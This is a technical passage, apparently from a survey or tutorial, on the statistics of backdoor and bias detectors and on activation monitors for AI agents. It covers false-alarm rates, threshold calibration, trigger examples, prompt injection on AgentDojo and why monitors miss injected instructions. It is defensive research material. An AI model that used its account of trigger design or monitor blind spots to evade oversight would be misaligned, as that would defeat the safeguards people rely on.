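Nobody can look up the base rate for a backdoor, meaning the share of inputs that trigger it, because the attacker decides when to use it. The rate might be one input in a million. If the model has no backdoor, the base rate is zero and every flag is a false positive.

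A detector with low precision can still be useful. If 100 of 100,000 digits had the faint trigger, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 2,000 others. Of the flags, 95% would be false, but a slower and more careful check would then have to cover only about 2,100 images. The chance that an image has the trigger would also fall from 1 in 1,000 before the check to about 6 in a million if the image isn't flagged.

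### Intrusion detection had this problem first

Computer security researchers have studied the same problem for decades. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is and guess that the chance is near 99%.

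Axelsson then imagines a small office network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two attacks that leave ten records each. If a detector caught every attack record and wrongly flagged one clean record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of attack records at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But if it wrongly flagged one clean record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does. AtPatch's figures fit that description, since its recall is already near 1 and almost all the room for improvement is in reducing false positives.

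False alarms do harm partly because, in Axelsson's view, a security officer who gets mostly false alarms soon learns to ignore all alarms. No experiments had tested this in intrusion detection, so Axelsson relied on studies of people who run power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

Newer methods haven't removed the problem. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning intrusion detectors still wrongly flag about one clean event in a hundred, with rare exceptions reaching one in a thousand. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks made up 0.01% of them, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule, but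 the activity had a legitimate business reason. If a backdoor detector flagged "Respond Spanish:", that would be the same kind of alert, because the switch in behaviour is real but somebody wanted it.

Security staff usually respond to a rule that fires too often by adding exceptions to it. Each exception makes sense to the person who adds it, but it also gives attackers a way to avoid detection. In the rules that *The Exclusion Ratchet* examined, an attacker could satisfy 64.1% of the exceptions based on file paths just by choosing the right filename. A defender who relabels a trained detector's false alarms as clean and retrains it could open a similar gap, which would be harder to see than a written exception.

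### The choice of clean inputs

The formula uses a single false-positive rate, but some clean inputs are far more likely to set off an alarm than others. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this for language-model agents, which carry out tasks with tools. One of its detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, the detector's precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. When attacks made up 0.1% of cases, its precision was 0.004.

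Those figures depend on the mix of clean cases. In the main test, 27% of the clean cases were "hard negatives", meaning negative examples that resemble positive ones. At a 2% base rate, precision rose to 0.117 with no hard negatives and fell to 0.039 when all the clean cases were hard negatives. Assuming 80% recall, the formula gives false-positive rates for these precisions of about 12% on the ordinary cases and 40% on the hard ones. The main test's false-positive rate is then the weighted average, 0.73 × 12% + 0.27 × 40%, or about 20%.

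Weng and colleagues took their clean examples from the ordinary test data. For a language model in daily use, the hard clean cases would include translation requests and other short phrases that change what the model does. In lending, they would include applications that narrowly passed or failed. If such cases are more common in use than in the test, the real false-positive rate will be higher than the published one, even at the same base rate.

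Detectors that judge a whole model have the same weakness. Khilar can also use the trigger-recovery statistic to decide whether a model has a backdoor, by comparing the statistic's highest value in that model with its highest value in clean models. The original false-positive rate came from clean models that were all trained with the same recipe. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so the detector wrongly classified them as backdoored.

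Khilar fixed this by rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size before comparing them. The method then flagged none of six clean models and still caught all 50 backdoored ones. But six clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still pass all six about 5% of the time. Someone who screens thousands of downloaded models, few of them backdoored, would need a much tighter bound on the false-alarm rate.

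### Several chances to raise a false alarm

Many detectors check one input more than once. If each check has a false-positive rate *p*, and the errors are independent, a clean input gets through *n* checks without an alarm with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how false alarms accumulate when a probe checks an agent repeatedly. If each check has a 5% false positive rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% with five checks, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with twenty.

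Real checks are rarely independent, and without that assumption, Gao shows that the total false-alarm rate lies somewhere between *p* and *np* (or 1, if *np* is larger). With ten checks at 5%, the total stays at 5% if the same clean inputs set off every check, and reaches 50% if no input ever sets off more than one. To find where a detector falls in that range, the tester has to group the checks by input, or by whatever unit takes up somebody's time when an alarm goes off, because testing more separate checks can't show this. For an agent, that unit may be a whole task with dozens of steps.

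AtPatch intervenes if any layer's map is flagged, but Weng and colleagues report false-positive rates per map, not per input. These rates cover all the columns within a map but don't combine the chances of a false positive across layers.

How much this matters depends on the number of layers and how often they err together. For a 12-layer model with independent errors, the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 2.0% per map, becomes 22% per input, and the highest, 9.9%, becomes 71%. With the 71% figure and the unfairness rate of 8.47%, only about 11% of the flags on COMPAS records would be right, compared with 48% if every false alarm appeared in all the layers at once. The actual share is probably between the two, because each layer builds on the output of the one before, so an odd but harmless input may look odd in several of them.

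The same uncertainty affects AtPatch's speed, because flagged inputs take longer. If the detector flagged 71% of clean inputs, the average delay would be about 0.6 milliseconds, more than the model itself takes.

AtPatch's accuracy figures don't show how often it flags clean images. It lowered accuracy by only 0.1% on average in the backdoor tests, and not at all on the three MNIST models. That could mean that it rarely does so, or that replacing a normal column with an average one seldom changes the answer. In the second case, false alarms would do little harm as long as the repair is automatic, but they would waste the time of anyone who had to review them.

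Raising an alarm only when several layers agree might reduce false alarms. If errors were independent at 2.0% per map, requiring flags in at least three of 12 layers would cut the false alarm rate per input from 22% to about 0.2%, and with recall near 1 in every map, the rule would miss almost no attacks. It would help much less if the layers tend to err on the same inputs. Researchers could check this by counting how many clean inputs in Weng and colleagues' test set had at least one flagged map and how many had at least three.

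A probe that scores every token has far more chances to raise a false alarm than one that scores each prompt once. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% per token and errors are independent, a clean prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure should be lower because neighbouring tokens have similar activations, but it is still hard to estimate from the per-token rate alone how many prompts someone will have to read.

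### When most text names no group

When faults are rare, a detector's precision falls but its AUROC doesn't change. Probes for demographic information in text can lose AUROC too, and Hai and Li (2026) worked out how much in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*.

A collection of letters might be labelled by the writer's sex even though most of the letters don't mention it. A probe reads a language model's activations on each letter and is meant to score men's letters higher than women's. Hai and Li define purity, α, as the share of texts that carry the labelled information. The other texts still have labels, but nothing in them helps predict those labels.

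Suppose the scores of texts that mention the writer's sex follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are a distance *s* apart. The remaining texts follow a third bell curve, centred halfway between. AUROC here compares a random man's letter with a random woman's, which gives three kinds of pair:

| Letters that mention the writer's sex | Share of pairs | Gap between the centres | Chance of the right order |
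|---|---|---|---|
| Both | α² | *s* | Φ(*s*/√2) |
| One of the two | 2α(1 − α) | *s*/2 | Φ(*s*/2√2) |
| Neither | (1 − α)² | 0 | 1/2 |

Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *x*. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2. Multiplying each share by its chance and adding up gives the purity law:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max}(\alpha) = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

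If the two groups are very far apart, both Φ terms are practically 1. The probe then orders every pair correctly unless neither letter mentions the writer's sex, and it has to guess on those. The ceiling is

$$1 - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

The ceiling is 1 when every text carries the information. When only 30% of texts do, 49% of pairs are guesses, so the ceiling is 1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755. It drops to 0.595 at 10% and 0.510 at 1%.

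Hai and Li tested the law on six language models and four demographic attributes (gender, race, religion and age). They filled templates such as "The ___ works as a ___" with pairs like "man" and "woman". They also made neutral versions with "person" or "individual" and labeled these at random. When every sentence named a group, the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. With 300 sentences, 30% of which named a group, it was between 0.67 and 0.73.

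That is a little below the ceiling, as expected for a probe with few training examples. Hai and Li measured *s* once for each combination, using only sentences that name a group, and then used the law to predict the AUROC at nine levels of purity. The average error was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst.

A more flexible probe can't exceed the limit, because the other sentences contain nothing for it to detect. Hai and Li also tried small neural networks, which did slightly worse than linear probes on most of the real data.

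Any separation *s* above about 4 gives a score of 1.000, so all 24 combinations got a perfect score even though their measured *s* ranged from about 8 to 40. A perfect score is therefore easy to get and is a poor measure of how strongly a model represents a group.

The ceiling matters mainly when nobody knows which texts reveal group membership. If words such as "man" or "woman" reveal it, an auditor who can find the sentences with those words can drop the rest and get back to an AUROC near 1.

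"Neutral" text may also carry information about gender. Hai and Li took neutral sentences about 16 occupations, nine mostly male and seven mostly female. A gender probe trained without neutral sentences still distinguished the two groups, with AUROCs between 0.688 and 0.873. When they made the labels of neutral sentences agree with the occupation's stereotype 75% of the time, the AUROC at low purity levelled off between 0.64 and 0.69, although the law predicts a fall towards 0.5. On real text, where labels and stereotypes often go together, a probe can exceed the ceiling by using the stereotype.

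### "Unbiased" or too little data

An auditor who gets an AUROC of 0.55 needs to know whether it could be luck. A probe that only guesses averages 0.5, but on a test of *n* texts, split evenly between the two groups, its result varies with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3*n*). Hai and Li use this to work out when an audit can detect a signal at all:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max}(\alpha) - \frac12 \;\ge\; \frac{z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma}}{\sqrt{3n}}$$

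Here δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm, and γ is the accepted chance of missing a real signal. The *z* values come from the standard normal curve. For δ = 5% and γ = 20%, they are 1.645 and 0.842, which sum to 2.487.

Suppose 5% of the texts name a group and the groups are far apart. The best possible AUROC is 1 − 0.95²/2 = 0.549, so the left side is 0.049. Solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{2.487^2}{3\times 0.04875^2} \approx 870$$

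At a purity of 1%, the same calculation gives about 21,000 texts. Halving the purity roughly quadruples the number needed.

The lowest detectable purity also depends on *s* when the signal is weak. Hai and Li give the approximation

$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta}+z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

With *s* = 1, those 870 texts would be enough only if about 17% of them carried the information.

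These are the minimum test set sizes for the best possible probe. The auditor needs additional texts to train the probe. On artificial data with a weak signal, trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the purity that the formula gives. Cross-validation, which reuses the same texts for training and testing in turn, made the results vary more than the formula assumes. Hai and Li recommend nearly doubling *n* to allow for this, which raises 870 to about 1,700.

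A small audit can fail no matter how much information the model holds. In an audit of 100 texts, 10 of which name a group, the AUROC has to reach about 0.595 to pass a test at the 5% level. The best possible probe averages 0.595 at this 10% purity, so even that probe would fail about half the time. If the AUROC is 0.55, Hai and Li would report the audit as "underpowered", not "unbiased". An auditor who got the same result from 10,000 such texts could conclude much more, because a strong signal at 10% purity would almost certainly have shown up.

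Auditors can also make the opposite mistake by running many tests. Hai and Li checked 24 combinations. By the formula for repeated checks, at least one would come up positive by luck 71% of the time if the tests were independent and each had a true 5% false-alarm rate. When Hai and Li repeated the whole procedure on pure noise, at least one test came up positive 83% to 95% of the time. The rate was higher because cross-validation had raised the false-alarm rate of a single test to between 7% and 11%. After they corrected for that and divided the 5% level by 24, the chance of any false alarm across all 24 tests was at most 3% in their larger simulations.

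### Demographic information is not a biased decision

All of these probes detect whether a model's activations carry information about a group. A model that reads "The woman works as a doctor" has to keep track of the word "woman" to continue with "she". We would therefore expect a probe to reach an AUROC of 1.000 on such sentences with any competent language model, fair or not. Hai and Li say that the result is evidence about representations and not about harm.

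Changing a defendant's race alters only 8.47% of the COMPAS model's predictions. A probe that perfectly told Black from white defendants could be used to flag every Black defendant's record as biased. If the share of altered predictions is about the same for Black and white defendants, about 8% of those flags would be right, no better than picking records at random. AtPatch's detector does better because its labels are based on whether predictions change.

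## Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

AtPatch's detector flags a column when its score is above 0.1, and all of AtPatch's published error rates depend on that threshold. Weng and colleagues chose it by testing on MNIST digits, then used it for every other dataset, for both backdoors and bias.

Suppose five triggered images have top column scores of 0.97, 0.92, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.12, and five clean ones have 0.45, 0.15, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.1 catches all five triggered images but also flags two clean ones. A threshold of 0.3 catches four and wrongly flags one, and a threshold of 0.5 catches three and wrongly flags none. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false alarms but misses more triggered images. It doesn't change how the images are ranked, so the AUROC stays the same.

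The false-positive rate can vary even when the threshold is fixed. AtPatch's varied fivefold and was highest for race in the COMPAS records. The detector missed nothing there, so a higher threshold might have removed some of those false alarms without causing any misses.

### The price of a miss and the price of a false alarm

Suppose a score *p* is the true probability of a fault, a false alarm costs *c*<sub>FP</sub>, a miss costs *c*<sub>FN</sub>, and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so it costs (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>FP</sub> on average. Not flagging costs *p c*<sub>FN</sub> on average. Flagging is cheaper when

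$$p\,c_{FN} > (1-p)\,c_{FP} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 is right if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, since 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Weng and colleagues chose 0.1 because it worked, without estimating how bad each error is, but their choice implies this ratio.

The rule only works with calibrated scores, meaning that a tenth of the cases scoring 0.1 have the fault, half of those scoring 0.5 do, and so on. Cross-entropy training pushes scores towards calibration, but only for data with the same mix of faulty and clean cases as the training set. AtPatch's training set pairs every faulty example with a clean one, so its detector learns probabilities suited to data in which half the inputs have the fault.

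To correct for this, the defender multiplies the odds by the real odds of a fault. If *s* is the score from balanced training and π is the base rate in use, the real probability *p* satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

When one input in a thousand is triggered, a score of 0.1 gives odds of 1/9 × 1/999, or about 1 in 9,000. Flagging such a column makes sense only if a miss is about 9,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A defender who thinks a miss is nine times as bad should raise the threshold to 0.991. For race in the COMPAS model, where 8.47% of records show the bias, a score of 0.1 means a real probability of about 1%, and the same defender's threshold would be 0.55.

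These corrections assume that the scores were calibrated on the balanced data. AtPatch's contrastive loss and its reconstructed triggers could each make the scores miscalibrated. The corrections also require the base rate, which the attacker controls in the case of a backdoor.

### Setting the threshold from clean scores

A defender can set a threshold without estimating probabilities or base rates by choosing a tolerable false alarm rate, say 5%. The defender runs the detector on clean inputs and puts the threshold where only 5% of them score higher. This requires neither examples of the fault nor calibrated scores, but a small sample of clean inputs may be unrepresentative by chance.

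Gao gives the number of clean cases needed to be sure, with a stated confidence, that an unlucky sample hasn't set the threshold too low. In the strictest version of the method, the detector raises an alarm only above the highest of *m* clean scores. Let *t* be the score that exactly 5% of all clean cases exceed. The defender doesn't know *t*, but the false-alarm rate stays within 5% as long as the threshold is at least *t*. The threshold is below *t* only if all *m* cases score below *t*. Each case does so with probability 0.95, so if the cases are independent, the chance that the threshold is too low is 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>.

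For a false-alarm limit α and an accepted risk δ of getting it wrong, the requirement is

$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With α and δ both at 5%, the defender needs at least 59 cases, since 58 would leave a risk of 5.1% and 59 leave 4.8%. Limiting the false-positive rate to 10% takes 29 cases, and limiting it to 1% takes 299. If attacks are so rare that the rate must be held to 0.1%, the defender needs 2,995.

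These minimums buy a very strict threshold, which may miss a lot of attacks. More clean cases allow a lower one. If the threshold is the *r*-th highest clean score, it is too low only when fewer than *r* of the cases score above *t*, so the condition becomes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{m-k} \le \delta$$

With 100 cases and a 5% limit, setting the threshold at the second-highest score carries a risk of 3.7%, and setting it at the third-highest carries a risk of 11.8%, so the defender can use the second-highest. With 372 cases, the defender can use the twelfth-highest.

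The cases have to be independent, so ten runs of one task don't count as ten cases. One of Gao's tests, on an agent that operates a web browser, had only 23 independent clean cases. That is too few to certify even a 10% limit, so the rule set no threshold and the detector never raised an alarm. Its false-positive rate of zero is therefore not evidence of its quality.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a less cautious version of the method. Masked diffusion models write text by filling in blanks, many at a time, instead of from left to right. The paper's detector, UNMASK, hides each token of the prompt in turn. For each token, it multiplies how much the predicted answer changes by how poorly the surrounding words predict the hidden token. The prompt's score is the highest of these products.

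Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the third-highest score among 50 clean prompts, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. In eight tests on models without a backdoor, the detector flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of new clean prompts.

The rule should produce about this much overshoot. A new clean prompt is equally likely to have any rank among the 51 prompts, so the chance that it scores above the third-highest of the original 50 is 3/51, or 5.9%. Any single set of 50 prompts could give a much higher false-alarm rate. By Gao's condition, a defender who sets the threshold at the third-highest of 50 scores can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 12%. Even with the highest score as the threshold, that bound would be 5.8%, slightly above the target.

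### A good ranking that caught nothing

Gao tested several monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the tool results an agent reads. The agent, built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case ten times. The monitors scored each attempt just after the agent received the planted instruction, to predict whether the agent would carry it out.

One monitor, a probe on activations averaged over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922. At the threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once. At the 10% threshold, it caught four.

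Part of the explanation is that the AUROC compares single attempts, whereas the threshold has to limit false alarms for whole cases. Gao therefore took the highest score among the safe attempts in each of 100 clean calibration cases and set the threshold at the second-highest of those 100 scores. Unsafe attempts can score well above typical safe ones and still fall below that threshold.

The other monitors, by contrast, raised too many false alarms. At thresholds meant for a 10% false alarm rate, a probe on the last token wrongly flagged 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), while a monitor that read only text and one that combined both signals each wrongly flagged 15 (20.0%). Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would occur by chance 0.17% of the time if the test cases resembled the calibration cases. The two sets evidently differed too much, even though they came from the same benchmark and only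 the users' tasks were different. A threshold set on clean scores guarantees the false alarm rate only for new inputs from the same source, and a backdoor detector's users may move on to new kinds of input within weeks.

Gao planned for at least 40 unsafe cases but got 38, so the audit formally counts as too small. Even so, catching none of the 38 rules out a detection rate much above 9%.

The monitors did better on the two benchmarks without agents. One that identified high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of them at the 5% setting. Another that predicted whether a model would refuse had an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72% of refusals. Gao also trained a version of the refusal monitor to do well only in the range below 10% false alarms. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms, so the monitor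 with the higher AUROC was the worse choice for a 10% limit. A similar attempt aimed at the 5% setting made detection worse.

### Replacing the flagged column

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. AtPatch repairs the attention map automatically and the model keeps running, so nobody has to review the alarm.

The repair uses averages that Weng and colleagues compute in advance from clean examples. For each layer and each column *k*, they store the average weight *Q<sub>i</sub>* that position *i* gives to token *k*. When the detector flags column *k*, AtPatch puts in the stored values and rescales the rest of each row:

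$$B_{ik} = Q_i, \qquad B_{ij} = A_{ij}\times\frac{1-Q_i}{1-A_{ik}} \quad (j\neq k)$$

For example, a row might have weights 0.15, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.70, where the last belongs to the trigger. If the clean average for that position is 0.25, AtPatch replaces the 0.70 with 0.25. The other three weights must then add up to 0.75 instead of 0.30, so AtPatch multiplies each of them by 2.5. The repaired row is 0.375, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.25.

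Weng and colleagues compared the repair with four older methods. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean data and then retrains. CARE adjusts the weights of the neurons it blames for the fault, IDNN switches such neurons off, and ADF retrains the model on examples of its own unfair decisions. These are the averages over nine backdoored models and seven tests of bias:

| Method | Attack success rate | Accuracy (backdoor tests) | Unfairness rate | Accuracy (bias tests) |
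|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 98.83% | 88.92% | 9.93% | 79.20% |
| Fine-Pruning | 8.28% | 75.41% | | |
| ADF | | | 2.83% | 73.87% |
| CARE | 7.62% | 68.58% | 2.03% | 77.36% |
| IDNN | 9.50% | 73.14% | 2.71% | 77.71% |
| AtPatch | 0.46% | 88.85% | 0.04% | 79.17% |

The older methods also remove most attacks, but they damage the model for everyone, while AtPatch changes it only when the detector raises a flag. Some of the gap may come from using the older methods on transformers, since they were designed for other networks.

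The researchers also tested AtPatch without each of its two parts in turn. Replacing random columns instead of flagged ones left most attacks working (see the section on locating faults). Leaving out the rescaling did less damage, but the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 photographs was still 22.37%, compared with 0.6% for the full method, and the unfairness rate for age in the census model was 9.31%, compared with 0.11%.

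The worked row suggests why rescaling matters so much. Without it, the weights would be 0.15, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. The trigger's 0.25 would still be 45% of the total, because the other tokens would keep the low weights that the trigger had caused.

### Why the false alarms barely affect accuracy

AtPatch's detector wrongly flagged 8.2% of clean attention maps in the CIFAR-10 test, yet accuracy rose from 81.74% to 81.92%. In the test for racial bias in the COMPAS model, it wrongly flagged 9.9%, and accuracy rose by 0.4 points.

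A false alarm replaces a normal column with an average normal column, which is often a small change. In the test with random columns on CIFAR-10, replacing one to three columns in every map of every image lowered accuracy to 78.65%, about 3 points below the original model. If false alarms do similar damage per image and affect 8.2% of images, they should lower accuracy by around 0.25 points. They may do somewhat more damage, since the detector probably picks out columns with unusually high attention, which affect the model's output more than random ones.

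Even constant false alarms might therefore lower accuracy by only a few points, so automatic repair can tolerate many of them. On CIFAR-10, a missed attack produces a wrong answer about 96% of the time, and an unnecessary repair does so about 3% of the time. If wrong answers are the only harm counted, a miss is roughly 30 times as bad as a false alarm, and the cost rule gives a threshold of about 0.03 for calibrated scores. If a flag instead meant rejecting the image or having a person check it, a false alarm would be much worse, and the same detector would need a much higher threshold.

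Nothing prevents a defender from using two thresholds, repairing at 0.1 and alerting a person only at 0.99.

### Steering only when the classifier reports bias

FairSteer applies the same idea to language models. Li and colleagues use the mean-difference direction from their 110 pairs of contrasting prompts as a steering vector *v*, which points from stereotyped answers towards unbiased ones. When the bias classifier gives a probability below 0.5 that the model's activation *a* is unbiased, FairSteer replaces *a* with *a* + *v*. By the cost rule, a cut-off of 0.5 treats unnecessary steering and missed bias as equally bad.

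To see what the classifier contributes, Li and colleagues also steered every input. These are the accuracies on BBQ, the benchmark of questions about stereotypes:

| Model | No steering | Steering every input | Steering flagged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.21% | 39.30% | 46.28% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.60% | 52.84% | 74.02% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.00% | 62.21% | 90.22% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.22% | 59.76% | 73.43% |

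(The paper also covers two Vicuna models, but it prints identical figures for both when FairSteer steers every input, so at least one row is probably a copying error.)

Steering every input made the two most accurate models in the table worse, probably because the vector pushes the model towards "not enough information", which is the wrong answer whenever the passage settles the question. Steering every input did reduce bias slightly more than steering only flagged ones. On ambiguous questions, it lowered Llama-3-8B's bias score from 13.62 to 0.71, while FairSteer's selective steering lowered it to 1.46.

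A false alarm does much more harm in FairSteer than in AtPatch, because FairSteer's repair pushes the model towards a particular answer. Altering every CIFAR-10 image with AtPatch lowered accuracy by 3 points, while steering every question with FairSteer lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by almost 9.

The BBQ results probably overstate how well the classifier works. Its data contained as many BBQ examples as the benchmark has questions, so it had probably seen most of the test questions, with their labels, during training. On UNQOVER, a different set of questions about stereotypes, Llama-3-8B's accuracy still rose from 20.84% to 58.01%. But UNQOVER's questions are deliberately unanswerable, so a method that steered every answer towards "not enough information" might also do well there.

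The best evidence on unnecessary steering comes from two sets of ordinary science questions outside the classifier's training data, ARC and OpenBookQA. No model's accuracy on either set changed by more than 0.2 points. Either the classifier rarely flags such questions or steering rarely changes the answers.

### One flag can be enough to repair the model

When UNMASK flags a prompt, it withholds the prompt from the model, so a false alarm leaves the user without an answer. It also reports the highest-scoring token as the suspected trigger, and Wang and colleagues use that token to remove the backdoor.

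One method for removing a backdoor uses two copies of the backdoored model. A frozen copy reads a clean prompt, while the other reads the same prompt with the suspected trigger inserted and is trained to match the frozen copy's predictions. A second term in the loss keeps the two copies in agreement on clean prompts. After 600 training steps on 512 clean prompts, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%. A language model rated the answers to clean prompts out of 5, and the average rating went from 3.57 before training to 3.56 after.

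A defender who can permanently remove a backdoor needs to catch only one triggered input, and so can accept lower recall than AtPatch, which has to catch every one because each miss lets an attack succeed. Even with a threshold so high that the detector catches just 10% of triggered inputs, the chance of at least one catch in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%, if the catches are independent. Attacks before the first catch still succeed, so this approach suits backdoors that do limited harm with each use. A false alarm could lead the defender to train the model to ignore a harmless word and leave the real backdoor in place.

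### Sending the doubtful cases to a second check

A flag can also lead to a closer look. Suppose that a second check always gets the right answer and costs *c*<sub>R</sub>. It is worth paying for when it costs less than either guess, which means

$$\frac{c_R}{c_{FN}} < p < 1-\frac{c_R}{c_{FP}}$$

If a miss carries a loss of 90, a false alarm 10 and a second check 1, the defender should let inputs through below a probability of 0.011, act at once above 0.9, and check everything in between. If the loss from a check rises to 5, the range for checking shrinks to between 0.056 and 0.5. At 9, the range disappears, leaving a single threshold of 0.1.

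*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds in this way. Its probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When the score falls between the thresholds, a language model classifies the request. The probe takes little extra compute because Gemini has already computed the activations, while a language model has to process the whole request again.

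Combining the probe with a Gemini 2.5 Flash classifier, which received 8% of requests, gave a lower error than either alone. The combination could also match the classifier's error at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving.

Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates. False alarms on ordinary requests have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. They explain that attacks are very rare, that flagging ordinary requests is almost never acceptable, and that occasionally flagging a harmless security question is acceptable.

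These weights seem to make a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as bad as a miss, but they apply to rates, not to single requests. With a base rate of π, the implied cost of one miss relative to one false alarm is

$$\frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} = \frac{5}{50}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

A miss counts for about 100 times as much as a false alarm if one request in a thousand is an attack, and about 10 times as much if one in a hundred is.

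A monitor that can interrupt a long session needs a threshold set for the session as a whole, because false alarms add up over many checks. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that scores every token of a user's requests and an agent's actions. They first set a separate threshold for each, then moved both together until the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. In new sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions.

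The validation set had 3,846 harmless sessions, so luck matters much less than with 50 prompts, and the kind of session matters more. At the same thresholds, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions but 5.73% of harmless requests about security. A threshold set on the difficult cases therefore rarely flagged ordinary ones. Setting it on ordinary coding sessions would have allowed a lower threshold, but that would have caused many more false alarms for people who work in security.

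The 0.56% amounts to 18 interrupted coding sessions. Alfano and colleagues also ran three language models on the full text of the same sessions, and each flagged between zero and three. Requiring a flag from one of those models before interrupting a session would have cleared at least 15 of the 18, but it would also let some attacks through. Kimi K3, one of the three, caught 72.7% of harmful passages in the main test, so a rule that requires its flag can't catch more than that. Google's arrangement limits this loss by acting on the highest probe scores without a language model's check.

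A good second check would be to run the suspect model twice, with and without the repair, and compare the answers. This would work better for most backdoors than having a language model read the text, because a trigger like "pls" looks innocent. In the earlier example of 100,000 digits, AtPatch's detector flags 99 triggered images and about 2,000 clean ones. Suppose the repair changes the answer for 90% of the triggered images (the rest already show the attacker's target digit, so the trigger does no harm) and for 5% of the clean ones. A person reviewing only the changed answers would look at about 190 images instead of 2,100, and nearly half would be real attacks instead of one in twenty.

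## Detecting unseen triggers, and triggers in other models

AtPatch's published error rates are for backdoors whose triggers its detector had already learned from reconstructions. A defender also wants to catch triggers that nobody has reconstructed.

A detector can encounter four kinds of unfamiliar cases. Suppose a defender has a model that agrees with wrong guesses after the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and trains a detector for it using questions about capital cities.

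| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The inputs | Chemistry questions that begin with "Quartz ledger:" |
| The trigger | A copy of the model that agrees with wrong guesses after a different phrase |
| The behaviour | A copy that writes insecure code after its trigger |
| The model | A backdoor in a model built on Qwen instead of Llama |

Real tests tend to change several of these at once. For instance, a new trigger usually comes in a newly trained copy of the model. A different base model is the hardest case for a probe, because a direction learned from one model's activations has no meaning in another's. Attention maps mean the same thing in every transformer, so a detector that uses them is more likely to work on a different base model.

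A variant of an old trigger can also look like a new one. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the trigger is a citation, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which makes a model label malicious prompts as benign. The researchers expected the model to accept any technical authority followed by a section number, but tests of 42 prefixes in ten categories suggested a narrower pattern. If a prefix works because it shares tokens with the original trigger, a detector that catches it has found the same backdoor again, which is little evidence of how it would do on a different one.

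### AtPatch on another dataset

Weng and colleagues trained AtPatch's detector on MNIST digits and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The attack success rate was 1.13%, close to the original 0.90%. They argue that because the detector takes attention maps as input, not pixels, it should work wherever a model over-attends to the trigger.

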